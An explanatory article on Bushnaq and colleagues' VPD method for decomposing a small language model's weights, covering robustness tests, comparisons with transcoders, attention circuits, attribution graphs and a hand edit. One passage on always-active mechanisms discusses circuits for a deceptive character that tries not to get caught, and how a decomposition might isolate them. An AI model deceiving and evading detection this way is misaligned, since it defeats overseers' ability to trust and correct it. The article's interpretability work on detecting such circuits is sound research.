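Bushnaq and colleagues' main argument for such a strict test is that it lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose that the components in a set $S_1$ explain the output on input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$. Any component that is in $S_2$ but not in $S_1$ is unimportant on $x_1$, so it may be present or absent there. Running both sets together should therefore still give approximately the right output on $x_1$, and by the same reasoning on $x_2$:

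$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big).$$

One could add a third and fourth input, and gradually build an account of a narrow skill such as closing brackets. One could then combine accounts of several skills into broader ones, and eventually into an account of the whole model.

The lookup table for the doubling network fails at the first step. Component 1 explains the first example and component 2 explains the second, but together they have a weight of 4 and give the wrong output on both examples.

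The pruning experiments show that an explanation can hold on the inputs used to test it and fail on others. In one task, the sentence named two people and the model had to choose a pronoun for the first. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. Pruning often found a circuit that chose the opposite gender to the second person's. This circuit worked on all the sentences used for pruning and failed whenever both people had the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on the same rule.

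The argument works only if the approximate equality holds for large combinations, not just pairs. An account of a broad set of behaviours would keep thousands of subcomponents that are unimportant on any given input, and the errors from keeping them could add up. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

### When interference noise adds up

Requiring perfect robustness would create a different problem in networks that run circuits in superposition. Idle circuits add a little interference noise to the active ones, and the network works because these contributions have different signs and mostly cancel. An adversary can undo the cancellation by choosing which idle circuits to remove.

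For example, suppose an active circuit's output has size 1 and each of 400 idle circuits adds either 0.01 or −0.01 to it, with random signs. The total noise is typically about 0.2, which the network can tolerate. But the adversary can remove just the 200 or so idle circuits with negative contributions. The remaining positive contributions add up to about 2, so the noise is now twice as large as the signal.

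The problem gets worse as more circuits share the network. With $n$ idle circuits of equal strength, ordinary noise grows like $\sqrt n$, while the worst case grows like $n/2$. If 10,000 idle circuits each contribute 0.002, the ordinary noise is still 0.2, but the worst case is 10.

A decomposition with one component per circuit would describe this network correctly but fail the strict test. It would pass only if many idle circuits were counted as important, and then the description of each input would no longer be short. The definition of mechanistic faithfulness that rules out the lookup table therefore also rules out the correct decomposition in networks that use superposition heavily.

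Bushnaq and colleagues try to separate the two cases by limiting the adversary. A flaw such as the lookup table's affects many inputs in the same way, while the sign of interference noise varies from input to input. In evaluation, they therefore give each subcomponent one source for the whole batch. Over 100 inputs with independent noise, an idle circuit's average contribution in the example shrinks from 0.01 to about 0.001. If the adversary keeps only the circuits with a positive average, it shifts the output by about 0.16 on average, which is no more than the ordinary noise, instead of by 2.

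This limit also fits how researchers would use a decomposition. To erase a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, they would choose one set of subcomponents to remove and use the edited model on all kinds of text. That set would be very unlikely to match the noise on a particular unrelated sentence, and if it did, the model's output would get worse only on that sentence.

Interference of this kind also occurs in trained models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) rewrites a one-layer transformer as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the model's loss by only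 0.01, which agrees with the idea that idle parts have little combined effect. But the researchers chose which connections to remove by the size of their effects, not their direction, so the result does not measure the worst case.

### How robust the decomposition is

At the end of training, the average KL divergence was 0.24 under random masks and 0.57 under the masks from the continuing adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues then ran new searches of different lengths on a batch of 128 texts, with one source per subcomponent for the whole batch. The last column makes the divergences easier to interpret by converting them into the typical probability the masked model gives to the original model's predictions, as a share of the original probability.

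| Search steps | KL divergence | Typical share of the original probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2% |
| 160 | 25.3 | about 1 in $10^{11}$ |
| 320 | 40.2 | about 1 in $3\times10^{17}$ |

A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is far worse than that. It gives high probability to the wrong tokens, even though the search has altered only what VPD classifies as unimportant.

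Interference noise is a less convincing explanation here than in the toy case, because the same masks do this damage across 128 texts. The search may still be adapting to the batch, since it can adjust about 39,000 sources and the batch has only about 65,000 token positions. Testing the masks on new text would help to show whether it is. If they did just as much damage there, the decomposition would have a systematic flaw.

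Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect much higher robustness is possible. They have no full answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which removals someone would perform to understand or edit the model, and on what data. If that work is unlikely to involve damaging combinations of removals, incomplete robustness may not matter.

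They apply the same reasoning to idle circuits, which they think really are slightly involved in the output. A description that leaves these circuits out is only mostly faithful, but it is much shorter and fails only in extremely rare cases. The importances could reflect this trade-off better if the predictor estimated how accurate a description would have to be before it needed to include a subcomponent, rather than whether the subcomponent matters. One decomposition could then provide both short, rough descriptions and longer, more exact ones.

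The search could also concentrate on removals that matter in practice. One proposal is to look mainly at combinations of the subcomponents that are important on other inputs in the same batch. Someone joining explanations of several inputs would run these combinations, so robustness to them would directly support the aggregation argument without requiring the decomposition to withstand every possible arrangement of noise.

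## How well the decomposition describes a small language model

Removals chosen by an adversary test the worst case, while milder removals show how much of a model's ordinary behaviour the decomposition keeps and allow a comparison with transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the milder tests on a small transformer they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public text dataset.

### Ten thousand pieces, about two hundred at a time

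The model has four layers, each with six attention heads and an MLP. VPD decomposed six matrices per layer: the query, key and value matrices, the matrix that writes the heads' results back to the residual stream, and the two MLP matrices. These 24 matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights. The other 39 million form the embedding table, which turns tokens into activations at the start and activations into predictions at the end. VPD did not decompose this table, so the decomposition doesn't explain anything the model stores there.

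VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents and trained them on about 13 billion tokens of text. By the end, 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million, and Bushnaq and colleagues call these alive. In their experience, there is usually a sharp gap between the average importances of used and unused subcomponents, which makes the cutoff less arbitrary. The table numbers the layers from 0, as they do.

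| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive at the end | Average with nonzero importance per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

An average token therefore uses 2.1% of the alive subcomponents, or eight to nine per matrix, while an undivided matrix can have rank up to 768. Storing 205 subcomponents takes at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the number of decomposed weights.

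These counts are also relevant to the packing theory. Every layer has fewer than 4,608 alive subcomponents, which is the maximum combined rank of its six matrices. A single matrix could still have more subcomponents than its rank, but the totals are far below the square of the neuron count. This fits Bushnaq's early results from GPT-2 Small.

Layer 1 has surprisingly few alive subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how often different subcomponents of an MLP's first matrix make large contributions to the same neurons at the same time. This happened especially often in layer 1, and they suspect that something went wrong when decomposing that layer.

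### How much performance is lost

The usual measure of a language model's performance is its cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. The table shows the loss of the original model and of the decomposed one under different masks, always without the leftover delta component. The perplexities are the exponentials of the losses.

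| Masks | Loss | Perplexity | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All masks 1 | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 17.1 | 26.9% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 11.8% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 19.1 | 11.3% |
| Equal to the importance | 2.99 | 19.9 | 9.4% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 20.5 | 8.0% |

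The last column shows how much of its total training compute the original model had used when its loss was the same as the reduced model's. The original model trained for 100,000 equal steps, so a value of 11.8% means that the reduced model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11,800 steps.

The row with all masks at 1 keeps every subcomponent, including the roughly 29,000 that are almost never important, so it shows only the effect of leaving out the delta component. The random masks remove more, but on average they still keep half of each subcomponent whose importance is zero. The first row with rounded masks tests whether the 205 subcomponents per token are enough by themselves, because it keeps those in full and removes everything else. In that test, the decomposition loses the benefit of almost nine tenths of the training compute.

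This sounds worse than a rise in perplexity from 15.0 to 18.9 because the loss falls very slowly late in training. The last 88% of the compute reduced it by only 0.23, and even the tiny increase from leaving out the delta component is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. The reduced model has lost much of what the original learned late in training, though it has kept most of what was learned earlier.

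VPD could score much better with rounded masks by training on them directly, but those scores would mean little, for the reasons given in the section on stochastic decomposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare this result with the GPT-4 sparse autoencoder mentioned earlier, which recovered 10% of the pretraining compute while replacing the activations at only one layer. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq had previously estimated that the best sparse autoencoders recovered less than a tenth or even a hundredth, and warned that inserting several at once could do more damage. VPD recovers a share similar to the GPT-4 autoencoder's while reducing all four layers. But Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison assumes both models had a similar balance between size and training data. The small model was trained on almost 800 tokens per weight, so its loss had probably levelled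 off more than GPT-4's, and the same increase in loss would count as more lost compute.

Another check is how closely the decomposition reproduces the model's hidden activations. VPD's training losses don't measure this, but under random masks the mean squared error was 0.41, not much higher than the 0.33 of a version trained to reduce it.

Text generated with the different masks mostly resembles the original model's. Even masks found by 20 steps of adversarial search don't produce complete nonsense. Longer searches do far more damage. Goodfire reports a KL divergence of 40 after 320 steps, compared with about 67 when all 24 matrices are set to zero.

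### Three ways to count active pieces

A decomposition can almost always reproduce a model more accurately by using more pieces, so comparing methods fairly requires looking at accuracy and sparsity together. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer transcoders, which each imitate one MLP, and with cross-layer transcoders. For each method, they replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. They left attention unchanged because the transcoders do not cover it.

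The transcoders used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in a batch so that an average of $k$ are active per token. The researchers trained versions with $k$ from 8 to 64.

A transcoder latent and a VPD subcomponent are different kinds of object, so the researchers counted active pieces in three ways:

- **Per module.** This is the number of active latents in each transcoder, or active subcomponents in each weight matrix.
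- **Per reconstructed MLP output.** VPD needs two matrices for each MLP, so 16 active subcomponents per matrix count as 32. In a cross-layer transcoder with 16 active latents per layer, all 64 can contribute to the last MLP's output.
- **By active parameters.** A per-layer latent reads and writes one direction in the residual stream, which takes 1,536 numbers. A VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix takes 3,840, as does a cross-layer latent that writes to all four layers.

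By all three counts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders of similar sparsity. But the transcoders were trained in the standard way, to reproduce each MLP's output, while VPD was optimized for the model's final predictions, which the test measures. Bushnaq and colleagues call this arguably unfair to the transcoders. VPD was also trained on about 26 times as much text, 13 billion tokens compared with 500 million, and the comparison doesn't show how much the transcoders would have improved with more.

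### What happened under matched objectives

The researchers therefore trained new transcoders to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with transcoders in place. When all four transcoders are in use, each receives either the original model's activations (the clean-input setting) or activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders (the error-propagating setting). A third setting replaces only one MLP at a time.

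A perfect copy of each MLP would do equally well in all three. The table shows how much the loss rose for per-layer transcoders and for VPD. A dash means that Bushnaq and colleagues don't single out a number in the text.

| Decomposition | Tested with propagated errors | Tested with clean inputs | Tested one MLP at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 | – |
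| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best | – |
| Transcoders trained one at a time | 0.56–0.99 | – | 0.13–0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer has an overall advantage here. With clean inputs, transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the same transcoders failed badly when tested under conditions different from their training, and cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. A transcoder trained with propagated errors seems to learn to compensate for the errors of earlier transcoders, so it no longer approximates its own MLP when those errors are absent.

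VPD's stability could have two causes, both of which Bushnaq and colleagues mention. One is that a masked model uses the original architecture and pieces of the original weights, so it performs part of the MLP's computation rather than a substitute for it. The other is that VPD trains on random subsets of matrices, which exposes it to something like all three settings. The experiment can't separate these causes because none of the transcoders trained on a similar mixture, which might have made them much less brittle.

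VPD's figures in the table are also higher than the 0.23 degradation from applying the same rounding to all 24 matrices at once. The two evaluations must therefore differ in some other way, so their absolute values are not directly comparable. Cao and colleagues have since trained VPD on models of up to eight billion parameters, which allows comparisons at larger scale.

### The intruder test

A decomposition is more useful if people can tell what each piece responds to. The intruder test measures one aspect of this. A language model sees five passages, four of which activate a given piece, and has to pick out the intruder that does not. If a piece responds only to closing brackets, for example, the intruder should be easy to find. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

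For a transcoder, a latent is active when its coefficient is not zero. A subcomponent can be active in two senses. It can have a high causal importance, or it can respond strongly to the current activations. The second quantity is

$$a_c=\lVert u_c\rVert\,(v_c^\top x),$$

where $x$ is the activation vector entering the matrix. A subcomponent with a large $a_c$ may still be unimportant if later parts of the network suppress its effect. In a model that uses superposition, strong responses should be more common than important ones.

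Bushnaq and colleagues used causal importance for the test, and the result depends heavily on the threshold. Scores improved drastically when they ignored importances below 0.1. With that threshold, VPD did about as well as transcoders trained in the standard way and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

They justify the threshold by noting that removing every subcomponent with an importance below 0.1 raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. A threshold for VPD also seems reasonable because BatchTopK already discards weak latents. But the average of 205 subcomponents per token includes weak subcomponents, so VPD's headline sparsity and its best interpretability score use different definitions of an active subcomponent.

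The test also covers only when a piece is important, not what it does. As Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, even randomised networks can get good interpretability scores, so a good score is weak evidence that a piece corresponds to a real mechanism.

### Why extra subcomponents should stay unused

Braun and colleagues expected parameter decomposition to avoid feature splitting because extra components have to fit into the same total weights. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated in their 2025 paper that the approach suggested a solution to feature splitting.

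The fixed sum is not enough by itself, because a filler component can cancel any excess, as in the lookup table of the previous section. Random masks prevent this cancellation.

The identity matrix from the section on stochastic decomposition shows what happens as the number of pieces grows. The correct answer has two subcomponents, which between them pass on any vector in a plane. Suppose a decomposition instead has $n$ narrow pieces for $n$ evenly spread directions, plus a filler. For an input along one of these directions, it marks only the matching piece as important. Under random masks, the typical error for an input of length one is

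$$\sqrt{\frac{k+k^2}{12}},\qquad k=\frac n2-1 .$$

The error is 0.56 with five pieces, 1.29 with ten, and 2.74 with twenty. Unlike a transcoder, which becomes more accurate with splitting, this decomposition gets worse with every piece added. Using spare subcomponents in VPD therefore offers no improvement over the correct two-piece decomposition.

### The test at half to four times the capacity

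To check this in the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents (about 19,000 to 156,000). They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. This definition gives lower counts than the one used for the figure of 9,972.

In all four runs, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, with about the same sparsity and accuracy, and left the extra capacity unused. The researchers report the same behaviour in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy networks and a smaller language model trained on simple stories. By contrast, transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of their latents.

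A larger transcoder could be finding new features instead of splitting old ones. To tell the difference, the researchers counted how many latents in the small per-layer transcoder had more than one match in the large one. Two latents matched if the directions they write had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the small transcoder's latents, 57% had more than one match. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the half-size run had more than one match in the largest run.

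VPD's low rate of multiple matches is weaker evidence against splitting than it appears. A subcomponent can have fewer than two matches because VPD did not split it, or because the other run contains no similar subcomponent. Results from repeated runs suggest that the second case is common. The nearly constant number of used subcomponents is therefore better evidence against splitting than the match rate.

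### Whether repeated runs find the same pieces

If a network has one true set of mechanisms, a good method should find it from any random starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method five times with different random seeds. They matched each piece from one run with the most similar piece from another, then averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

| Pieces compared | Average similarity of the best match |
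|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder latents, standard training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, standard training | 0.61 |
| Directions that VPD subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| Directions that VPD subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder latents, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD components, after grouping | 0.32 |
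| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |

VPD is about as consistent as transcoders trained on the final output, and much less consistent than transcoders with standard training. Whole subcomponents score lower than their separate directions because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their input and output directions. The VPD results are still far from random, since the same comparison before training gives 0.13 for directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents.

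Different VPD runs therefore use about the same number of pieces but often divide the weights differently. The researchers are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that one network may have many equally faithful decompositions, just as networks can often compute the same thing in many ways. They consider faithfulness more important than consistency. But if several decompositions are equally good, a researcher needs some further reason to call any one of them the network's mechanisms.

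### Mechanisms in use on almost every token

In the comments on Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement, a reader raised a more basic objection. The method seems to rely on each component affecting only a small share of tokens, but the circuits most worth understanding may be active much more often. The reader's examples were circuits for a deceptive character who tries not to get caught and for steering a story towards a happy ending. These might be active on one token in 10,000 during pretraining, but much more often after further training if they were driving dangerous behaviour. The reader also doubted that transformers in general are very sparse, but thought small ones might still have sparse explanations because the world they model probably does.

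The respondent answered that VPD can find components that are in use almost all the time. For example, the model's general tendency to attend to the previous token relies mainly on one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Two circuits that are both active on a large share of tokens would be harder to separate. The respondent did not know whether VPD could separate them in practice, but said that doing so would lower the training loss unless the circuits were always active together.

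A small calculation supports this. Suppose two circuits need one subcomponent each and are active on independent random fractions $p$ of tokens. If VPD separates them, an average token needs $2p$ subcomponents. If it mixes them, so that each subcomponent contains some of both circuits, it needs both subcomponents whenever either circuit is active, an average of $2(2p-p^2)$. Separating the circuits therefore saves

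$$2p(1-p)$$

subcomponents per token. The saving is largest when each circuit is active half the time, and it is the same at 99% as at 1%. Frequent use alone does not remove the incentive to separate circuits. What matters is how often one is active without the other.

If hundreds of circuits really are active on every token, even a perfect decomposition will give a long account of each token. Circuits can also become active together after further training, which makes them harder to separate. If a circuit for deception always ran alongside circuits for ordinary competence in the data, VPD would have no basis for separating them. Researchers would need to include text on which the model is competent without being deceptive, and to find such text they may already need some idea of what they are looking for.

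## Circuits, attention and edits in the decomposed language model

A list of ten thousand subcomponents explains little without an account of what they do together. Bushnaq and colleagues worked this out by hand for a few behaviours of the 67-million-weight model. They studied attention in layer 1, traced two predictions from input to output, and rewrote a small part of the model.

### How attention splits into pairs of subcomponents

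An attention head scores a query against each key by taking their dot product, then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

VPD decomposes the query and key matrices separately. Query subcomponent $c$ reads a direction $v_{Q,c}$ in the residual stream and writes a vector long enough to cover all six heads. Head $h$ receives only its own part of that vector, $u^h_{Q,c}$. Key subcomponents work in the same way. The model also rotates queries and keys according to their positions, which makes a score depend on the distance between the two tokens. If $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the activations at the current position and the earlier one, and $R_{t-s}$ is the rotation for that distance, multiplying out the two sums gives

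$$\text{score}^h_{t,s}=\sum_{c,c'}\big(v_{Q,c}^\top x_t\big)\,\big((u^h_{Q,c})^\top R_{t-s}\,u^h_{K,c'}\big)\,\big(v_{K,c'}^\top x_s\big).$$

Apart from the small leftover components, the score is therefore a sum of contributions from pairs of subcomponents. The first factor measures how strongly the current token activates the query subcomponent, and the last measures how strongly the earlier token activates the key subcomponent. The middle factor depends only on the weights and measures how well the vectors these two subcomponents write line up in that head at that distance.

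Layer 1 has 15 alive query subcomponents and 48 alive key subcomponents, which make 720 possible pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues used the middle factor, adjusted for the subcomponents' sizes and usual signs, to find pairs that interact strongly. They then used the full product to see what those pairs do on particular texts.

The contributions add up in the scores but not in the attention weights, because each token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. A pair that raises one token's score by 3 multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by about 20, but this makes little difference if another pair has raised a different token's score by 10.

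### Attending to the previous token

Head 1 in layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to that token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a query subcomponent, q:316, and a key subcomponent, k:329. These are the nearly always active subcomponents from the previous section, and each is the largest in its matrix. Their interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at long ones, in head 1 and other heads.

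Both subcomponents have substantial weights in several heads, as do most of the layer's query and key subcomponents, so this alone is weak evidence that the heads share a computation. Ablation provides stronger evidence. Removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on this behaviour.

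Removing q:316 also removes every other pair it belongs to. To test the pair itself, Bushnaq and colleagues subtracted only its contribution from the scores on example prompts. Attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with k:119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets, newlines and common words such as "and". This pair interacts more strongly at longer distances and directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Its range differs between heads, and head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back. One subcomponent can therefore serve two behaviours, so it is natural to explain attention in terms of query-key pairs.

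Queries and keys determine only where a head gets information. To study what information the heads move, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that each head reads from and writes to. The heads involved in previous-token behaviour seemed to read mostly different information, which would let the layer carry forward more information than a single head could. But the overlaps were close to those of random matrices, so this is only weak evidence.

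These findings come from the layer whose MLP decomposition Bushnaq and colleagues suspect is faulty. Repeated runs of VPD often divide the weights differently, so another run might describe the same behaviour with different pairs. The ablation results still show that one rank-one piece of the query matrix controls much of a behaviour spread over several heads, which no analysis of single heads would have isolated.

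### Detecting "it is" and "there is"

Another query subcomponent, q:308, responds strongly to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but it is usually important only when a word such as "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. After "he" or "they", it responds just as strongly but is rarely important.

The difference arises because a query subcomponent can affect the output only by changing attention, which requires a matching key on an earlier token. The two main matches for q:308 are k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". These pairs act mostly in head 3 and more weakly in head 5. They presumably help because "there is" and "he is" tend to precede different kinds of text, though Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace how later layers use the result.

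The detector is crude, since a verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two key subcomponents also overlap in function, and the researchers do not know whether a larger model or a later layer would have a cleaner detector.

### How to draw an attribution graph

To follow a prediction through all four layers, Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs, in which each node is a subcomponent at a token position and each edge estimates how much one node directly influenced another. Let $a_c=v_c^\top x$ be the activation of subcomponent $c$, and let $g_c$ be its causal importance. The attribution from an earlier subcomponent $c'$ to a later one $c$ is

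$$\text{attr}(c'\to c)=\Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{*} a_{c'}\,g_{c'} .$$

This is a gradient attribution like those in APD, but between two activations. The factor $g_{c'}$ removes sources that are unimportant on this prompt.

The star means that the calculation stops gradients at every subcomponent other than the source. Suppose each unit of A raises C directly by 0.5 and also raises B by 2, while each unit of B raises C by 1. The ordinary gradient from A to C is $0.5+2\times1=2.5$, which includes both the direct effect and the effect through B. Stopping the gradient at B leaves only the direct 0.5. If A has an activation of 3 and an importance of 1, its attribution to C is 1.5. The route through B appears as two separate edges, from A to B and from B to C. Direct edges can skip layers because every layer writes to the same residual stream.

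An average of 205 subcomponents are important for each token, so even three words involve about 600, and many of these affect only other predictions. The researchers therefore prune the graph to the subcomponents that matter for one prediction. They freeze the subcomponents and train a new set of importances for that prompt alone, starting from the original values. The loss is $-\log p$ plus a penalty on the importances, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen next token.

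They pruned in two ways. Plain pruning sets each subcomponent's mask equal to its importance, so it tests only whether the remaining subcomponents can produce the right word. Adversarial pruning uses both random masks and masks from a short adversarial search, so the remaining subcomponents also have to work when some of the pruned ones are present.

With only one prompt, the adversary could easily tailor its masks to interference noise, because its sources can't be shared across many texts as they are on batches. The researchers therefore let the adversary control only subcomponents that were important on the original prompt, and set the masks of the rest at random.

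### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Adversarial pruning kept 150 subcomponents for this prediction, and plain pruning kept six. The table shows the probability of "her" when each graph's subcomponents stay in place and the rest are masked in different ways.

| Subcomponents kept | Masks equal to importances | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
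|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

Four of the six subcomponents form a pathway that carries information about gender. Two in the first MLP respond to "princess", then one in the value matrix and one in the output matrix of layer 3 attention move the information to "lost". The query and key subcomponents involved are active on almost every token, so the information seems to arrive through ordinary attention to the previous token. The other two subcomponents, in the layer 2 MLP, form a second pathway that responds to the verb "lost" and makes an object pronoun more likely.

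Almost the same subcomponents make up the two strongest pathways in the larger graph. Removing the last subcomponent of the gender pathway from the original model changes its top prediction to "his", which confirms that this pathway matters outside the pruned graph. However, one of the MLP subcomponents is active not only on female names and text about women, but also in various other contexts, including scientific ones.

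A parallel analysis of "The prince lost his crown" gave a graph of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same token positions in the princess graph. Plain pruning again kept six. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the prince's six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". The male pathway seems less specific to gender than the female one. The researchers suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

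### What the six subcomponents leave out

In an ordinary test, with everything else off, the six-part circuit predicts the right word more confidently than the full model does, and it also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". But the prediction disappears when other subcomponents important on the prompt are partly present in a bad combination, because the six do not suppress the pathways that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the remaining subcomponents in the larger graph probably do some of this suppression.

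The problem did not appear under random masks, which raised the small graph's probability to 0.969. Pruning with random masks alone produced a graph of 14 subcomponents that failed the adversarial test just as badly. On the sentence about the lady, however, random masks lowered the probability to 0.275.

The gap between 150 and six overstates the effect of the adversarial test, because the plain pruning also used a penalty on importances about 11 times as high. In the bracket case below, the penalties differed only by a factor of two and the graphs still had 158 and 14 subcomponents, so the adversarial test does seem to have a large effect.

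Bushnaq and colleagues also regard a circuit that outperforms the full model as a sign of unfaithfulness. But their larger graph reaches a probability of 1.000 under plain masks, so this sign does not distinguish the two graphs. The pruning loss rewards any increase in the probability of "her", even beyond the model's own 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative loss that would remove this incentive by rewarding a match to the model's full set of probabilities at that position.

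The larger graph isn't complete either. Its probability falls to 0.443 after only four steps of adversarial search, and longer searches might lower it further. Some of the damage to both graphs could also come from interference noise, because restricting the adversary reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### Confirming a dependence in the original model

Ablating parts of the original model doesn't require an adversary, so it avoids this uncertainty. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for the text "< u , v", where the model gives a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket ">" coming next.

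| Removed from the original model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| One of two leading MLP subcomponents | 0.158 or 0.243 |
| Both of them | 0.046 |
| The graph's layer 1 attention outputs | 0.015 |
| The graph's layer 2 attention outputs | 0.020 |
| The graph's layer 3 attention outputs, except one | 0.498 |

The exception in layer 3 seems to act like a constant that sets the size of later activations, so removing it disrupts the prediction. Without the layer 2 outputs, the model still predicts a bracket but can no longer determine which kind. The probability of ")", for example, rises from 0.079 to 0.279.

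The layer 1 result also provides a check on the masks. When the researchers removed the same attention outputs from the pruned graph, the probability of ">" was 0.021 under adversarial masks, close to the original model's 0.015, but stayed at about 1.000 under plain masks. Plain masking therefore missed a dependence that also appears when the original model is ablated. Since that ablation involves no adversary, the dependence cannot be an artefact of the adversary exploiting noise.

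### Doubts about other ways of finding subnetworks

When announcing the work, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that these results cast some doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods. Many of those methods search for a small set of parts that reproduces a behaviour when everything else is removed or replaced with activations from other inputs, but they do not look for the worst combination of removals.

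*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) supports the general concern. It compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same automated method. Circuits are usually scored with a measure based on KL divergence, but in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score agreed less often with the intact model's answers. When the test replaced missing activations with averages instead of values from other inputs, the share for one method rose from 24% to 46%, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

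*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier findings that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary, and that good average scores can hide failures on individual inputs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines the problem of circuit non-uniqueness, in which two circuits with little overlap both preserve a model's performance on the same task. If that happens, researchers cannot tell from performance alone which circuit the model uses.

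*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) checks its circuits by replacing the activations of all other nodes with their averages. It reports that the circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from inputs the explanation treats as equivalent. Circuits that the researchers found unsatisfying scored well on an easier test, which patches in activations from another prompt.

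None of this shows that a particular published circuit is wrong. The GPT-2 circuit that identifies a sentence's indirect object, for example, consists of whole attention heads and covers many prompts, while the six-part graph covers only one. A circuit tested on varied inputs is less likely to succeed by accident. A small circuit can also be a correct account of what is sufficient for a behaviour, though not of everything the model does. Researchers would need to run adversarial tests on the published circuits to find out whether they are wrong.

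### Rewriting the model's emoticons

If subcomponents are real working parts, changing one should change the model in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They couldn't just link the colon to "o", because colons have many other uses. But several subcomponents in the second matrix of the layer 2 MLP are active on the first character of an emoticon and rarely active elsewhere, even when the same character appears outside an emoticon.

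They chose one of these subcomponents, $u v^\top$, kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes. If $\hat e_o$ is the unit-length direction that makes the token "o" more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, the new matrix is

$$W'=W-\big(u+\alpha\,\hat e_o\big)v^\top .$$

Subtracting $uv^\top$ removes the old subcomponent. The new subcomponent has a minus sign because $v^\top x$ is negative on emoticons, so the two negatives cancel and "o" becomes more likely. The edit needs no training once the decomposition exists.

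They compared it with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small low-rank matrix to add to them. Each training example was a token where the chosen subcomponent was important, plus the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded "o" as the next token and penalised changes to the predictions on the surrounding tokens.

| Comparison with the hand edit | Side effects on surrounding tokens | Side effects on other text |
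|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 10 examples | LoRA better | Hand edit better |
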